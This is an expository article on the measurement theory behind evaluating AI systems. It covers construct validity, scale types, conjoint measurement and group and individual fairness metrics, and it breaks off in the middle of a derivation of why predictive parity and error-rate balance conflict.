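# Measuring fairness and capability in AI systems: construct validity and measurement scales

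## How an unobservable property is measured

Measuring an AI system's fairness and capability means assigning numbers to two properties that nobody can observe directly. Fairness concerns how the system treats the people and groups it affects, and capability is what it can do under stated conditions. Developers publish figures for both when they release a system, and other people rely on them when deciding whether to buy, study or regulate it.

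An evaluator sees only a system's outputs, such as right or wrong answers and decisions to accept or turn down applicants. Concluding from these that the system is fair or reasons well is an inference, and it rests on assumptions that may be false. Psychologists, education researchers and political scientists have studied such inferences since the mid-twentieth century, and AI researchers have borrowed most of their vocabulary.

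### Height and socioeconomic status

Even height takes some assumptions to measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, a paper that set out the social scientists' vocabulary for researchers on algorithmic fairness, begin with it. Someone measures a person N times with a ruler. Each reading differs a little from the true height h, because the ruler tilts, its marks are coarse or the reader slips:

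ĥₙ = h + εₙ

Here ĥₙ is the nth reading and εₙ is its error. The usual assumption is that the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a small variance σ². Then the average of the readings approaches h as the number of readings, N, grows. If the errors are also independent, the typical error of the average is σ/√N, so taking four times as many readings halves it.

The assumption about the errors can fail. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, but men do it more often and by a larger amount. The average of such reports converges on h + b, where b is the mean overstatement, so collecting more reports doesn't remove b. Because b is larger for men, a comparison based on these data would exaggerate the height gap between men and women. Errors that differ between groups matter so much for fairness because they can't be told apart in the data from real differences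 between the groups.

Height also needs a definition. It usually excludes shoes and hair, though someone designing a doorway might include them. For a person who uses a wheelchair, sitting height may be the relevant quantity.

Socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others, has no ruler at all. A researcher has to infer it from things such as income, wealth, education and occupation. The simplest course is to use income alone. Write s for status, i for true income and î for recorded income. The researcher then assumes two things:

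s = i and î = i, hence s = î

The equation s = i treats income as if it were status, and î = i treats the records as exact. The income data cannot establish the first of these. A different researcher might assume i = 4s², or might assume that status sets only an average around which incomes scatter at random. The choice has consequences. Under s = i, a person with four times the income has four times the status; under i = 4s², the same person has only twice the status, although both formulas put people in the same order. (How much arithmetic a score can bear depends on its type of scale.)

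Either assumption can fail on its own. An artist with a fortune and a small income has a higher status than s = i implies. The assumption about records failed in Universal Credit, the British benefits system, which added up the wages that reached a claimant's account during a rolling one-month period. Human Rights Watch reported that a worker who received £1,000 on March 30 and again on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month and so lose benefits.

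### The basic terms

Status is a *construct*, a property that researchers cannot observe directly but infer from what they can observe. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, used the word for an attribute that psychologists postulate in people and assume is reflected in their test performance. AI researchers also apply it to systems, treating both reasoning ability and fairness as constructs.

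An *indicator* is an observable quantity used as evidence about a construct, such as income for status. It becomes a *proxy* when someone uses it as if it were the construct. Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, gives the example of a hiring tool that rates "employee quality" by average salary over the past three years. Such a tool would make existing gender and racial pay gaps look like gaps in quality.

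A *latent variable*, such as s, is the unobserved quantity that represents the construct mathematically. The *measurement model* is the mathematical link between the latent variable and its indicators, including the errors. *Operationalisation* is the procedure that stands in for the construct and yields a number. For status, this would mean naming the records to consult, the period they cover and the formula to apply to them.

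### Reliability

*Reliability* is the degree to which repeated measurements of an unchanged thing agree. Many American school districts have rated teachers with "value-added" models, which estimate a teacher's effectiveness from changes in pupils' test scores. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience, received 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Jacobs and Wallach think it extremely unlikely that his teaching had changed that much, and the scores are hard to defend unless it had. Measurements that differ over time can still be accurate if the thing measured has changed, as when adults get shorter with age.

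A measurement can also be stable without capturing the intended property. A payroll record can return the same figure every time and still leave out the artist's fortune. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, points out that a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) can reproduce its score perfectly while covering too little of what it is supposed to measure.

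Methodologists use "validity" in two ways. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) describes one school that requires a valid score to be free only of bias, meaning error in a consistent direction, so a noisy score may still be valid on average. The other school also requires a valid score to be free of large random error. Adcock and Collier adopt the first usage in their paper. The second is safer when an evaluator tests an AI system only once, because a single test doesn't show the average score.

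### Construct validity

*Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measurement of the named construct. It is a property of that interpretation, not of the test, as Messick (1995) argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*. Scores on the same arithmetic questions may support a claim about arithmetic but not one about intelligence.

Messick named two threats to validity. A test may leave out part of the construct (underrepresentation), or it may measure something outside it (construct-irrelevant variance), as when a history test is written in such difficult prose that poor readers fail even if they know the history. Answer formats can create a similar problem for language models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that about a fifth require answers in a particular format, which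 a model may fail to follow even when it has the right answer.

Jacobs and Wallach divide the evidence for construct validity into seven aspects. The table applies each to income as a measure of socioeconomic status.

| Aspect | What it asks | Income as a measure of status |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? | A chief executive scores higher than a barista. |
| Content validity | Does the procedure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Income leaves out wealth, education and occupation. |
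| Convergent validity | Do the scores agree with established measures of the same construct? | Income should agree in part with broader measures of status; the disagreements point to what it misses. |
| Discriminant validity | Do the scores track other constructs only as far as those constructs are really related? | A perfect correlation with gender would be a warning sign. In the United States, so would no correlation with race. |
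| Predictive validity | Do the scores predict related things that did not go into them? | Income should predict some of what people buy. |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the scores bear out well-supported beliefs about the construct? | People with lower scores should have worse health. Wealthy students with low incomes are an exception. |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on the scores? | Universal Credit paid some claimants with irregular pay dates less than it owed them. |

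Several of these checks have limits. A new measure is suspect if it disagrees with an established one, but probably unnecessary if it agrees completely. Agreement also proves little if both measures share the same flaw. The last aspect, consequences, is the most disputed, and some accounts of validity exclude it. Messick included it, but he counted harm to a group as a measurement fault when the test caused it by measuring something irrelevant. He considered the unwelcome results of an accurate test a problem of social policy.

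Construct validity is always a matter of degree, and Cronbach and Meehl show how a researcher might put bounds on it. Suppose a psychologist defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a supposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that two measures have in common, so at least 0.40², or 16 per cent, of the test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. Suppose the test also correlates 0.60 with success on a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity. This suggests that creativity accounts for at least 0.60², or 36 per cent, of the reliable variance, and at most 84 per cent. The lower bound is tentative, because the test and the laboratory problem might overlap in something other than creativity. Even so, such a range is far more informative than the statement that a test "is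 valid".

### Four levels, and the gaps between them

The seven aspects help to detect a mismatch between a score and a construct. To locate it, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a scheme that Adcock and Collier devised for political science, where researchers had long argued over how to measure things like democracy. It has four levels:

1. The *background concept* is everything that people mean by a word.
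2. The *systematised concept* is an explicit definition, which specifies what observable things count and how they combine.
3. The *measurement instrument* is the set of procedures that carries out the definition, such as guidelines for human annotators, a classifier or a scoring rule.
4. The *measurements* are the numbers that come out.

Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The background concept takes in every group and every sense of "demean". To systematise it, a team might choose three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and a list of linguistic patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or with a disease. Each pattern k has an indicator cₖ, the number of times it occurs in a given output of the system. The extent of demeaning text in that output is the sum:

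D = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_K

The instrument might consist of trained annotators, written guidelines and a program that adds up their counts. Applying it to a collection of outputs produces the measurements.

An error can enter at each step. If the team leaves slurs off the list of patterns, the definition doesn't cover the whole concept, and an output full of slurs may score zero however carefully the annotators work. If a bug drops one of the counts from the sum, the instrument no longer matches the definition. Using a plain sum also assumes that every pattern should have the same weight.

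Once the instrument is ready, researchers choose which outputs to score. In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) consider a team that wants to know how often a search assistant stereotypes people in ordinary use, but takes its sample from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The team would greatly overestimate the rate, even with a perfect definition and perfect annotators. The last opportunity for error comes in interpreting the results, when a reader takes a low count for three groups as proof that the system demeans nobody.

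The scheme is useful in practice because it separates disagreements about the concept from disagreements about its implementation. Members of the groups concerned can argue about whether slurs count as demeaning without knowing any programming, while engineers can check whether the program adds correctly. According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often skip from the first level to the third, which leaves their conceptual choices implicit in the instrument. They cite mathematical reasoning, for which the benchmark MATH starts from problem-solving ability and FrontierMath starts from what AI might contribute to mathematical research, so scores on the two do not necessarily measure the same thing.

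Some practitioners say that existing evaluations work well enough and that everyone already uses them. Wallach and colleagues respond that "well enough" is inadequate once the systems are in wide use. This is reasonable, but they argue from examples and do not test whether evaluations built on the four levels are better. The scheme also does not specify what is worth measuring or what anyone should decide based on the result, as Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge for their own extended version.

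### From psychological testing to AI

The term "construct validity" came from a committee of American psychologists that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what a publisher should investigate before releasing a test. An employer who gives applicants a task with blocks only needs to know whether the score predicts good work, and can find out by correlating scores with job performance. A test of anxiety has no such outside standard. Cronbach and Meehl proposed testing the interpretation like a scientific theory, by stating what else should be true if the test measures anxiety and then checking. In their illustration, the scores correlate 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale and 0.45 with fellow students' ratings of tenseness. They show almost no correlation with vocational aim, which counts against the rival idea that the test measures academic ambition.

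People can come to trust a measure more than the standard that first justified it. They originally trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold, but they now trust thermometers more than that sense.

Over the following decades, researchers proposed many more kinds of validity, and Adcock and Collier counted 37 adjectives that scholars had attached to the word. Messick brought these kinds back together by treating them as different sorts of evidence about what a score means.

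The measurement of fairness developed in the same field. After the United States outlawed discrimination in employment and in federally funded education in 1964, test researchers began to ask whether ability tests were biased. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace the formal criteria of fairness that these researchers proposed between 1966 and 1976. Some are mathematically identical to criteria that AI researchers introduced decades later. The earlier work had largely stopped by the end of the 1970s, without agreement on which criterion to use.

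AI researchers began to take construct validity seriously only around 2020, and they have applied it unevenly. Of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4 per cent offered some evidence of construct validity, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The 53.4 per cent is a generous count because it includes papers that only pointed to the realism of their tasks.

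Fairness and capability therefore raise the same problem of inference, and developers tend to report each as a single number, such as a percentage of correct answers or a gap between two groups. The two can also be confused. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. BBQ-accuracy, a score from a social bias benchmark, ranked the models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks. Weak agreement among bias benchmarks might only mean that their designers understand bias differently, but that would not so easily explain the stronger agreement with reasoning benchmarks, which an earlier analysis by other researchers had also suggested. Companies often report BBQ-accuracy as their only bias score when they release a model, so a reader who takes it as evidence of fairness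 may be looking at a second measure of capability.

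## What different kinds of scale allow a number to say

A score can validly measure a property without supporting every calculation someone might do with it. For example, if we know only how people rank in socioeconomic status, we can't say that one person has twice the status of another. The same problem arises when an evaluator averages benchmark scores or calls one model twice as capable as another.

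### Stevens's four types of scale

The usual classification of scales came out of a dispute over whether anyone can measure human sensation. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, appointed in 1932, debated this for seven years. Its 19 members still disagreed in their final report, mainly about what "measurement" means. One member argued that a numerical law of sensation is meaningless until someone explains what it means to add two sensations.

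Stevens, a Harvard psychologist whose loudness scale the committee had used as its test case, replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) with a broader definition of measurement as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules. He argued that different rules lead to different types of scale. The types differ in how freely one can replace the numbers without losing information, and the fewer replacements a scale permits, the more its numbers convey.

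The AI examples in the table come from *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025), which proposes a general theory of measurement for AI systems.

| Type | Permitted transformation | What the numbers convey | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one exchange of labels | Same or different | A code for a model's architecture |
| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing function | Order | A position on a leaderboard |
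| Interval | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | Order and the relative size of differences | A latent ability score |
| Ratio | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | All of these, and ratios | Energy use in kilowatt-hours |

If a database codes transformers as 1 and convolutional networks as 2, swapping the codes loses no information. Leaderboard positions do have an order, but the gap between first and second place may be much smaller than the gap between second and third.

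Temperature is the standard example of an interval scale. Twenty degrees Celsius is twice 10, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, so the ratio depends on the scale. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the rise from 20 to 30 on both scales. A latent ability score, which item response theory estimates from patterns of right and wrong answers, would work the same way. Its zero is arbitrary, so a score of 2 doesn't mean twice the ability of a score of 1. Perrier calls this example hypothetical, and researchers dispute whether published AI indices have equal intervals.

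Energy has a true zero, so a training run that uses 400 kilowatt-hours uses twice as much energy as one that uses 200. The ratio is the same in megajoules (1,440 to 720).

The classification leads to the rule that a claim based on a scale is meaningful only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permitted transformation. Stevens used this rule to sort statistics. Medians suit ordinal data because the system in the middle of a leaderboard stays there under any transformation that preserves order. An item at the mean is certain to stay there only if the transformation is linear, so means require an interval scale.

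### An average that depends on the scale

Suppose two systems take two tests, each marked out of 100.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Mean | Mean of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 30 | 60 | 7.48 |
| System B | 55 | 60 | 57.5 | 7.58 |

A has the higher mean, but B leads if the evaluator takes the square root of each score first. Square roots preserve the order of the scores, so A still wins the first test and B the second, but they compress high scores more than low ones, so A loses much of the benefit of its 90. If the scores show only the order of the systems' capability, neither column of averages is more valid than the other, and "A is more capable on average" fails Stevens's rule. To defend that statement, an evaluator would need a reason to think that the ten points between 30 and 40 represent as much capability as the ten between 80 and 90.

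Equal intervals within each test still wouldn't be enough, because the two tests may have different units. If the evaluator doubles every score on the second test, A's mean becomes 75 and B's becomes 87.5. A leads by 35 points on the first test and trails by 30 on the second, so it stays ahead only if a point on the second test counts for less than about 1.17 points on the first. If both tests have true zeros, the evaluator could use the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two scores. It is 52.0 for A and 57.4 for B, and changing either test's units multiplies both figures by the same amount, so B stays ahead.

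Some comparisons of averages hold under any increasing transformation, as long as the same one is applied to both tests. If system C scores 80 and 50 and system D scores 40 and 75, C's higher score is above D's higher score, and its lower score is above D's lower score. C therefore has the higher average under every such transformation, even though D scores higher on the second test. A and B don't meet this condition because A has both the highest score and the lowest.

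Much of the work on fairness relies on comparisons between groups of people, which have the same weakness. Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, describe a mathematics test that shows only the order of children's proficiency. Boys might score significantly higher than girls on the original marks but not on the squared marks, or the reverse. The researcher's conclusion about a sex difference would then depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers, which most researchers make without noticing.

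The average of a set of harm grades depends on how much harm each grade represents. On a scale from 1 to 5, two outputs graded 1 and 5 have the same average as two outputs graded 3. But if each grade represents twice as much harm as the one below it, the grades are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the averages become 8.5 and 4. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found 36 that distinguish levels of severity, only 14 of which give a principled justification for the levels. The others rely on their authors' judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason. Yu and colleagues also warn that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm.

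### Building a scale from comparisons

Stevens accepted any consistent rule for assigning numbers, which some later critics, notably the psychologist Joel Michell, thought far too permissive. The *representational theory of measurement*, which behavioural scientists and mathematicians developed from the 1950s on, is stricter. It requires that the numbers reflect observed relations and that a proof establish which features of the numbers those observations justify. Luce and Suppes set out the main results in *Representational Measurement Theory*.

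The theory starts with a set of objects and a relation between them. For AI, the objects might be systems and the relation "at least as capable as", written ≽. It must meet two conditions:

- *Completeness*: for any systems a and b, either a ≽ b or b ≽ a, or both (a tie).
- *Transitivity*: if a ≽ b and b ≽ c, then a ≽ c.

The aim is to find a function φ that gives each system a number such that a ≽ b exactly when φ(a) ≥ φ(b). For a finite set, let φ(a) be the number of systems that a is at least as capable as, counting a itself. If a ≽ b, then by transitivity a's count includes every system in b's count, so φ(a) ≥ φ(b). If a ≽ b is false, completeness gives b ≽ a. Then b's count includes every system in a's count and also b itself, which a's count leaves out, so φ(b) > φ(a). Completeness and transitivity are therefore sufficient for φ to exist on a finite set. They are also necessary, because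 the relation ≥ on numbers is complete and transitive.

If φ gives three systems the scores 1, 2 and 3, the scores 5, 6 and 900 represent the same comparisons equally well. A function represents these comparisons if and only if it is a strictly increasing function of φ. This *uniqueness* result makes the scale ordinal. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) treats the existence of a numerical representation and its uniqueness as the two fundamental problems of measurement. In this approach, an evaluator has to prove the scale type from the observations and can't just declare it.

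Richer observations lead to stronger scales. Someone measuring mass can compare two objects on a balance and can also put both on the same pan, and so can require that φ(a and b together) = φ(a) + φ(b). If the comparisons meet a few further conditions, φ is unique except for its unit, which makes mass a ratio scale. *Measurement* (Narens and Luce, 1986) connects the scale type to the symmetries of what is measured. For example, doubling every mass would not change the result of any comparison on a balance, so these comparisons cannot determine the unit.

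### Equal intervals without addition

The physicist Norman Campbell concluded that psychologists couldn't measure anything, because they had no equivalent of adding two objects' weights by putting both on one pan of a balance. AI evaluators have the same problem, since they can run two systems together but have no reason to expect the pair's capability to equal the sum of the two systems' capabilities.

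In 1964 Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that equal intervals don't require this kind of addition. The economist Gerard Debreu had published a related result in 1960. Luce and Tukey's method, *additive conjoint measurement*, applies when two factors jointly affect an outcome whose levels can be ordered, as a tone's intensity and frequency affect its loudness. For AI systems, the outcome could be the success rate, and the two factors could be the system and the task. The rates below are invented.

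| | Hard task | Middle task | Easy task |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| System 2 | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| System 3 | 70% | 80% | 90% |

The method uses only the order of these nine rates and the ties among them:

1. Check that the systems come in the same order on every task, and the tasks in the same order for every system. Here they do.
2. Look for a trade-off. System 2 does as well on the hard task as System 1 does on the middle task (50 per cent). The step from System 1 to System 2 therefore exactly makes up for the step from the middle task to the hard one.
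3. Look for another step between systems that makes up for the same change of task. System 3 does as well on the hard task as System 2 does on the middle task (70 per cent).
4. Conclude that the step from System 2 to System 3 is as large as the step from System 1 to System 2, since each offsets the same difference in difficulty.

Repeating this produces evenly spaced marks, like those on a ruler. Equal steps between marks can correspond to unequal changes in the raw percentages. On the hard task, the success rate rises by 30 points in the first step and 20 in the second.

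The table must also pass a test called the Thomsen condition. Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the systems' values, and h, m and e are the easiness of the hard, middle and easy tasks. If the outcome depends on the sum of a system's value and a task's easiness, the tie at 50 per cent means that s₂ + h = s₁ + m, and the tie at 80 per cent means that s₃ + m = s₂ + e. Adding the equations and cancelling the shared terms gives s₃ + h = s₁ + e, so System 3 on the hard task must tie with System 1 on the easy task. Both score 70 per cent, so the table passes. If System 1 had scored only 60 per cent on the easy task, every row and column would still be in order, but no additive scale could fit the table.

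The full theorem also requires enough systems and tasks to match the trade-offs, and every gap must be small enough to cross in a finite number of equal steps. Under these conditions, both factors have interval scales. The only changes allowed are adding a separate constant to each scale and multiplying both scales by the same positive number.

AI evaluators would find these conditions hard to check. Measured success rates contain sampling error, so exact ties are rare, and evaluators can't obtain a system with exactly the ability needed to match a given trade-off. Whether the steps are equal depends on choosing addition as the rule for combining the factors. Replacing each value with its exponential represents the same data equally well, but the factors then multiply and the equal differences become equal ratios.

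Some AI researchers get to a strong scale more directly, by defining one. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, set a task's level from p, the share of the world's population that would succeed at it:

L = −log_B(p)

With B = 10, a task that 10 per cent of people can do is at level 1 and a task that 1 per cent can do is at level 2. A language model estimates p by extrapolating from the test results of narrower groups. Romero and colleagues treat the levels as a ratio scale in Stevens's sense, and the formula does have the right form, since level 0 means that everyone succeeds and a different B changes only the unit. But the scale measures how rare success is. Level 4 is twice level 2 because one person in 10,000 succeeds instead of one in 100, which doesn't show that the task takes twice the ability. The ratios also depend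 on where the zero lies. An earlier rule of thumb that Romero and colleagues revise, L = log_B(√B/p), puts every task half a level higher. The tasks at levels 1 and 2 would move to 1.5 and 2.5, and the second level would no longer be twice the first.

### Systems that no single number can rank

All of these constructions assume that the systems already have an order. A cautious evaluator might call one system at least as capable as another only if it does at least as well on every task. This relation is transitive but usually incomplete. If A does better than B on one task and worse on another, neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds. They aren't tied either, because a tie would require equal scores on every task.

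The problem gets worse as an evaluator adds tasks. If the winner on each of ten tasks were an independent coin toss, one of the two systems would win all ten in only one of 512 comparisons, on average. Real results are much less random because a strong model tends to do well on many tasks. Still, adding a task can break a ranking that requires one system to win every task, and it can't restore a ranking that is already broken.

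No function φ can represent an incomplete relation exactly, because any two numbers are either equal or in order. A leaderboard that ranks model A above model B by mean score adds information that the task-by-task comparison didn't contain about how much each task should count. *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) gives a medical example. Doctors record whether each of four symptoms is present, and two patients each have two symptoms, but not the same two. The total might indicate how ill the patients are, while the pattern might indicate different diseases. Two models that each pass two of four safety tests could differ in the same way.

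An evaluator can compare every pair of systems by ranking one above the other if it wins on most tasks, but the resulting order may not be transitive. Suppose three systems finish in the order A, B, C on one task, B, C, A on a second and C, A, B on a third. Then A beats B on two of the three tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. No score φ can match these results, because it would have to satisfy φ(A) > φ(B) > φ(C) > φ(A).

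Evaluators can report separate scores instead of a total, or limit their claims to a stated set of tasks. They can also choose weights for a particular use and state the weights they chose. A hospital and a software company might weight the same tests differently and rank the same systems in opposite orders without either being wrong.

### Perrier's programme for AI

Perrier would like AI researchers to settle these matters before they compare systems. The proposal combines the representational theory with measure theory (the mathematics underlying probability), metrology (the science of physical measurement and its standards) and the methods psychologists use for latent variables. Researchers would use physical instruments for the hardware, where engineers already measure energy and voltage in standard units. They would use latent-variable methods for a system's behaviour and its interactions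 with people.

Perrier suggests that every measurement claim should state four things: the objects and relations under study, the number system, the function that connects them, and the transformations that leave the meaning unchanged. Stating these would have helped in comparing A and B. An evaluator who declared that any increasing transformation was allowed would see at once that the comparison of means was unjustified. To allow only linear transformations, the evaluator would have to give a reason.

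A second suggestion is to define an "AI observable" as a measurable function from the possible states of an AI system to the real numbers. Here "measurable" means that, for any range of values, the states that produce a value in that range form a set that the measurement can distinguish. Perrier argues that vague notions such as "understanding" need a definition of this kind before anyone can compare systems on them. But this requirement rules out little, because practically any program that turns a system's outputs into a score would meet it, even one that counts commas and is labelled a measure of "understanding".

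The paper is an extended abstract and doesn't do the difficult work of proving a representation theorem for any property of AI systems, or showing that "at least as capable as" is complete or transitive for any real collection of them. Perrier lists incomplete and intransitive orderings among the obstacles but gives no data on how often they occur. The existence of stable latent attributes in AI systems is a hypothesis of the programme, to be judged by whether the resulting measurements are consistent and predict well. Perrier also accepts that purely axiomatic methods are often too rigid for systems this complex, and expects much of the measurement to rely on statistical models.

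### Do the rules forbid useful statistics?

Statisticians objected to Stevens's rules almost from the start. The best-known objection is a story by the psychometrician Frederic Lord. In Lord (1953), *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*, a retired professor who taught his students never to average test scores sells shirt numbers to football teams from a vending machine. The freshmen complain that their numbers are too low, and the professor hears that someone has tampered with the machine. A statistician finds that all the numbers originally in the machine have a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16.0, while the 1,600 that the freshmen bought have a mean of 50.3. The test statistic is

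(54.3 − 50.3) / 16.0 × √1600 = 10

Random sampling would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, whatever the distribution of the numbers. The professor protests that shirt numbers are only labels, and the statistician answers that "the numbers don't know that". The professor then draws more than a billion samples from the reshuffled machine and finds only two with means as far off as the freshmen's. The rules seem to prohibit averaging nominal data, but here it has led to a sensible conclusion.

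Zand Scholten and Borsboom reply that the statistician's conclusion is about the machine, not the players. The shirt numbers are labels for players, but he uses them as evidence of how far the machine is biased towards low or high values. They argue that this bias has an interval scale, so the test complies with Stevens's rules.

Velleman and Wilkinson also think that the scale type depends on the question, but they see this as an argument against the rules. In their example, guests at a reception received consecutively numbered raffle tickets, and the winning number was 126. One guest checked whether it matched hers, using it as a label. She then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, using it as a count. Software that required her to declare the number's scale type in advance would have ruled out one of these valid uses.

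Benchmark scores can also be read in two ways, as counts or as amounts of capability. If each of the two tests had 100 questions, A answered 120 correctly in total and B answered 115. Those counts remain true even if taking square roots reverses the ranking. The reversal matters only to someone who treats the score as an amount of capability. Stevens's rule is therefore more convincing as a check on conclusions than as a ban on calculations. Velleman and Wilkinson similarly recommend analysing the data first, then asking whether the conclusion needs a stronger scale than the data can plausibly have.

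They also object that percentages, the form in which most accuracy and error rates appear, don't fit any of the four types because percentages have fixed limits at both ends. Their other objection is that a strict classification wastes information. An instrument with slightly uneven intervals isn't quite on an interval scale, but treating its readings as ranks would discard nearly all their information about distance. Stevens conceded that averaging ordinal scores often "leads to fruitful results", and said that the error depends on how unequal the intervals are.

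Even a scale with a true zero and equal units doesn't settle every comparison. Time and speed both have these properties, but Velleman and Wilkinson cite the psychologist Norman Anderson's point that measuring a process by its duration or by its speed may give different statistical results. Suppose one system takes 10 minutes on one task and 30 on another, while a second system takes 18 minutes on each. The second system is faster by average time, at 18 minutes against 20, but the first is faster by average speed, at 4 tasks an hour against 3.3. A user who needs each task done once, in sequence, will finish sooner with the second system, while a user who spends an equal number of hours on each kind of task will get more done with the first.

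## Defining fairness as a quantity

Most measures of fairness compare the rates of a system's decisions or mistakes across groups of people, such as women and men. An evaluator must choose which rates to compare, and a system that looks fair by one comparison can look unfair by another. Researchers have proved that a system can satisfy some of the most popular measures at the same time only in special cases.

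### Comparing groups

Courts in the United States use tools that estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. Suppose such a tool labels each defendant high-risk or low-risk. Two years later, an evaluator can sort the defendants into four groups by their label and whether they were arrested again.

| | Labelled low-risk | Labelled high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | True negatives (TN) | False positives (FP) |
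| New arrest | False negatives (FN) | True positives (TP) |

The evaluator fills in a separate table for each group and calculates the following rates, where N is the number of people in the group.

| Rate | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (p) | (TP + FN) / N | Share of the group with a new arrest |
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / N | Share of the group with a high-risk label |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | Share with a high-risk label among people with no new arrest |
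| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (FN + TP) | Share with a low-risk label among people with a new arrest |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | Share with a new arrest among people with a high-risk label |

*Demographic parity*, also called statistical parity, means that the groups have equal selection rates. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a guide to software for assessing AI systems, defines it as statistical independence between the prediction and group membership. The definition ignores actual outcomes, so a tool could satisfy it by labelling the same share of each group at random. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it suitable for hiring or university admissions, where a law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting new arrests.

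*Error-rate balance*, or equalized odds, means that the groups have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Among people with the same outcome, the chance of a wrong label is then the same in every group. A weaker version, equal opportunity, covers only people who actually have the outcome being predicted.

*Predictive parity* means that the groups have equal positive predictive values. If 60 per cent of the women labelled high-risk are arrested again, so are 60 per cent of the men labelled high-risk.

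*Calibration* applies to scores instead of labels. It means that people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome in every group. A stricter version also requires the score to equal that chance, so that 30 per cent of the people who score 0.3 are arrested again.

A calibrated score can still lack predictive parity. Suppose the tool labels people high-risk if they have either of two scores. In both groups, 50 per cent of people with the lower score are arrested again, as are 90 per cent of people with the higher score. If one group's high-risk members are split evenly between the two scores, its PPV is 70 per cent. If three-quarters of the other group's high-risk members have the lower score, its PPV is 60 per cent.

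### Comparing individuals

A company can satisfy demographic parity and still treat people badly, as Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, pointed out. For example, it could select the right number of people from a minority but deliberately choose unsuitable ones. They proposed *individual fairness*, the principle that a system should treat similar people similarly. For any two people x and y, it requires that

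D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how different the two people are with respect to the task. M(x) is the list of probabilities that the system gives x each possible outcome, and D is the distance between two such lists. For a yes-or-no decision, D is the difference between the two people's chances of a yes. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70 per cent chance of a loan, the other's chance must be between 60 and 80 per cent.

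This condition rules out most fixed cut-offs. If a bank lends to everyone with a credit score of at least 600, applicants with 599 and 600 get opposite results, so D is 1 even though the two are almost identical. The bank would have to use some randomness, so that the chance of a loan rises gradually with the score. Giving everyone the same chance would also meet the condition, but it would be useless to the bank. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the rule that meets the condition with the least loss to the bank, a standard optimisation problem that a computer can solve efficiently.

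Measuring d is the hard part. The condition compares d with a difference in probability, so ranking pairs of people by similarity isn't enough. Dwork and colleagues call justifying the similarity measure one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it, and that it should be public and open to revision. If nobody knows the true similarities, the measure may reflect the best approximation that society has agreed on.

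Jacobs and Wallach think this phrase hides the difficulty, because similarity is *essentially contested*: people have lasting disagreements about what it properly means, often because their values differ. For example, some American college admissions offices add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students. An applicant with a lower score from a poor school might then count as identical to one with a higher score from a rich school. The condition can be applied with or without the extra points, so we can't use it to determine whether adding them is fair.

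Individual fairness guarantees demographic parity only if the groups are close together on the similarity measure. If one group has much lower creditworthiness on average, a bank can treat similar applicants similarly and still lend to a much smaller share of that group. To equalise the lending rates, it would have to relax the requirement of similar treatment for some pairs of applicants from different groups. Dwork and colleagues describe how to do this while preserving as much similar treatment as possible, and call the result "fair affirmative action".

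### Why the group measures conflict

The conflict between predictive parity and error-rate balance follows from the definitions of the rates. A group of N people has base rate p.

1. The number of people with a new arrest is pN. The tool labels a share (1 − FNR) of them high-risk, so TP = pN(1 − FNR).
2. Rearranging the formula for PPV gives FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
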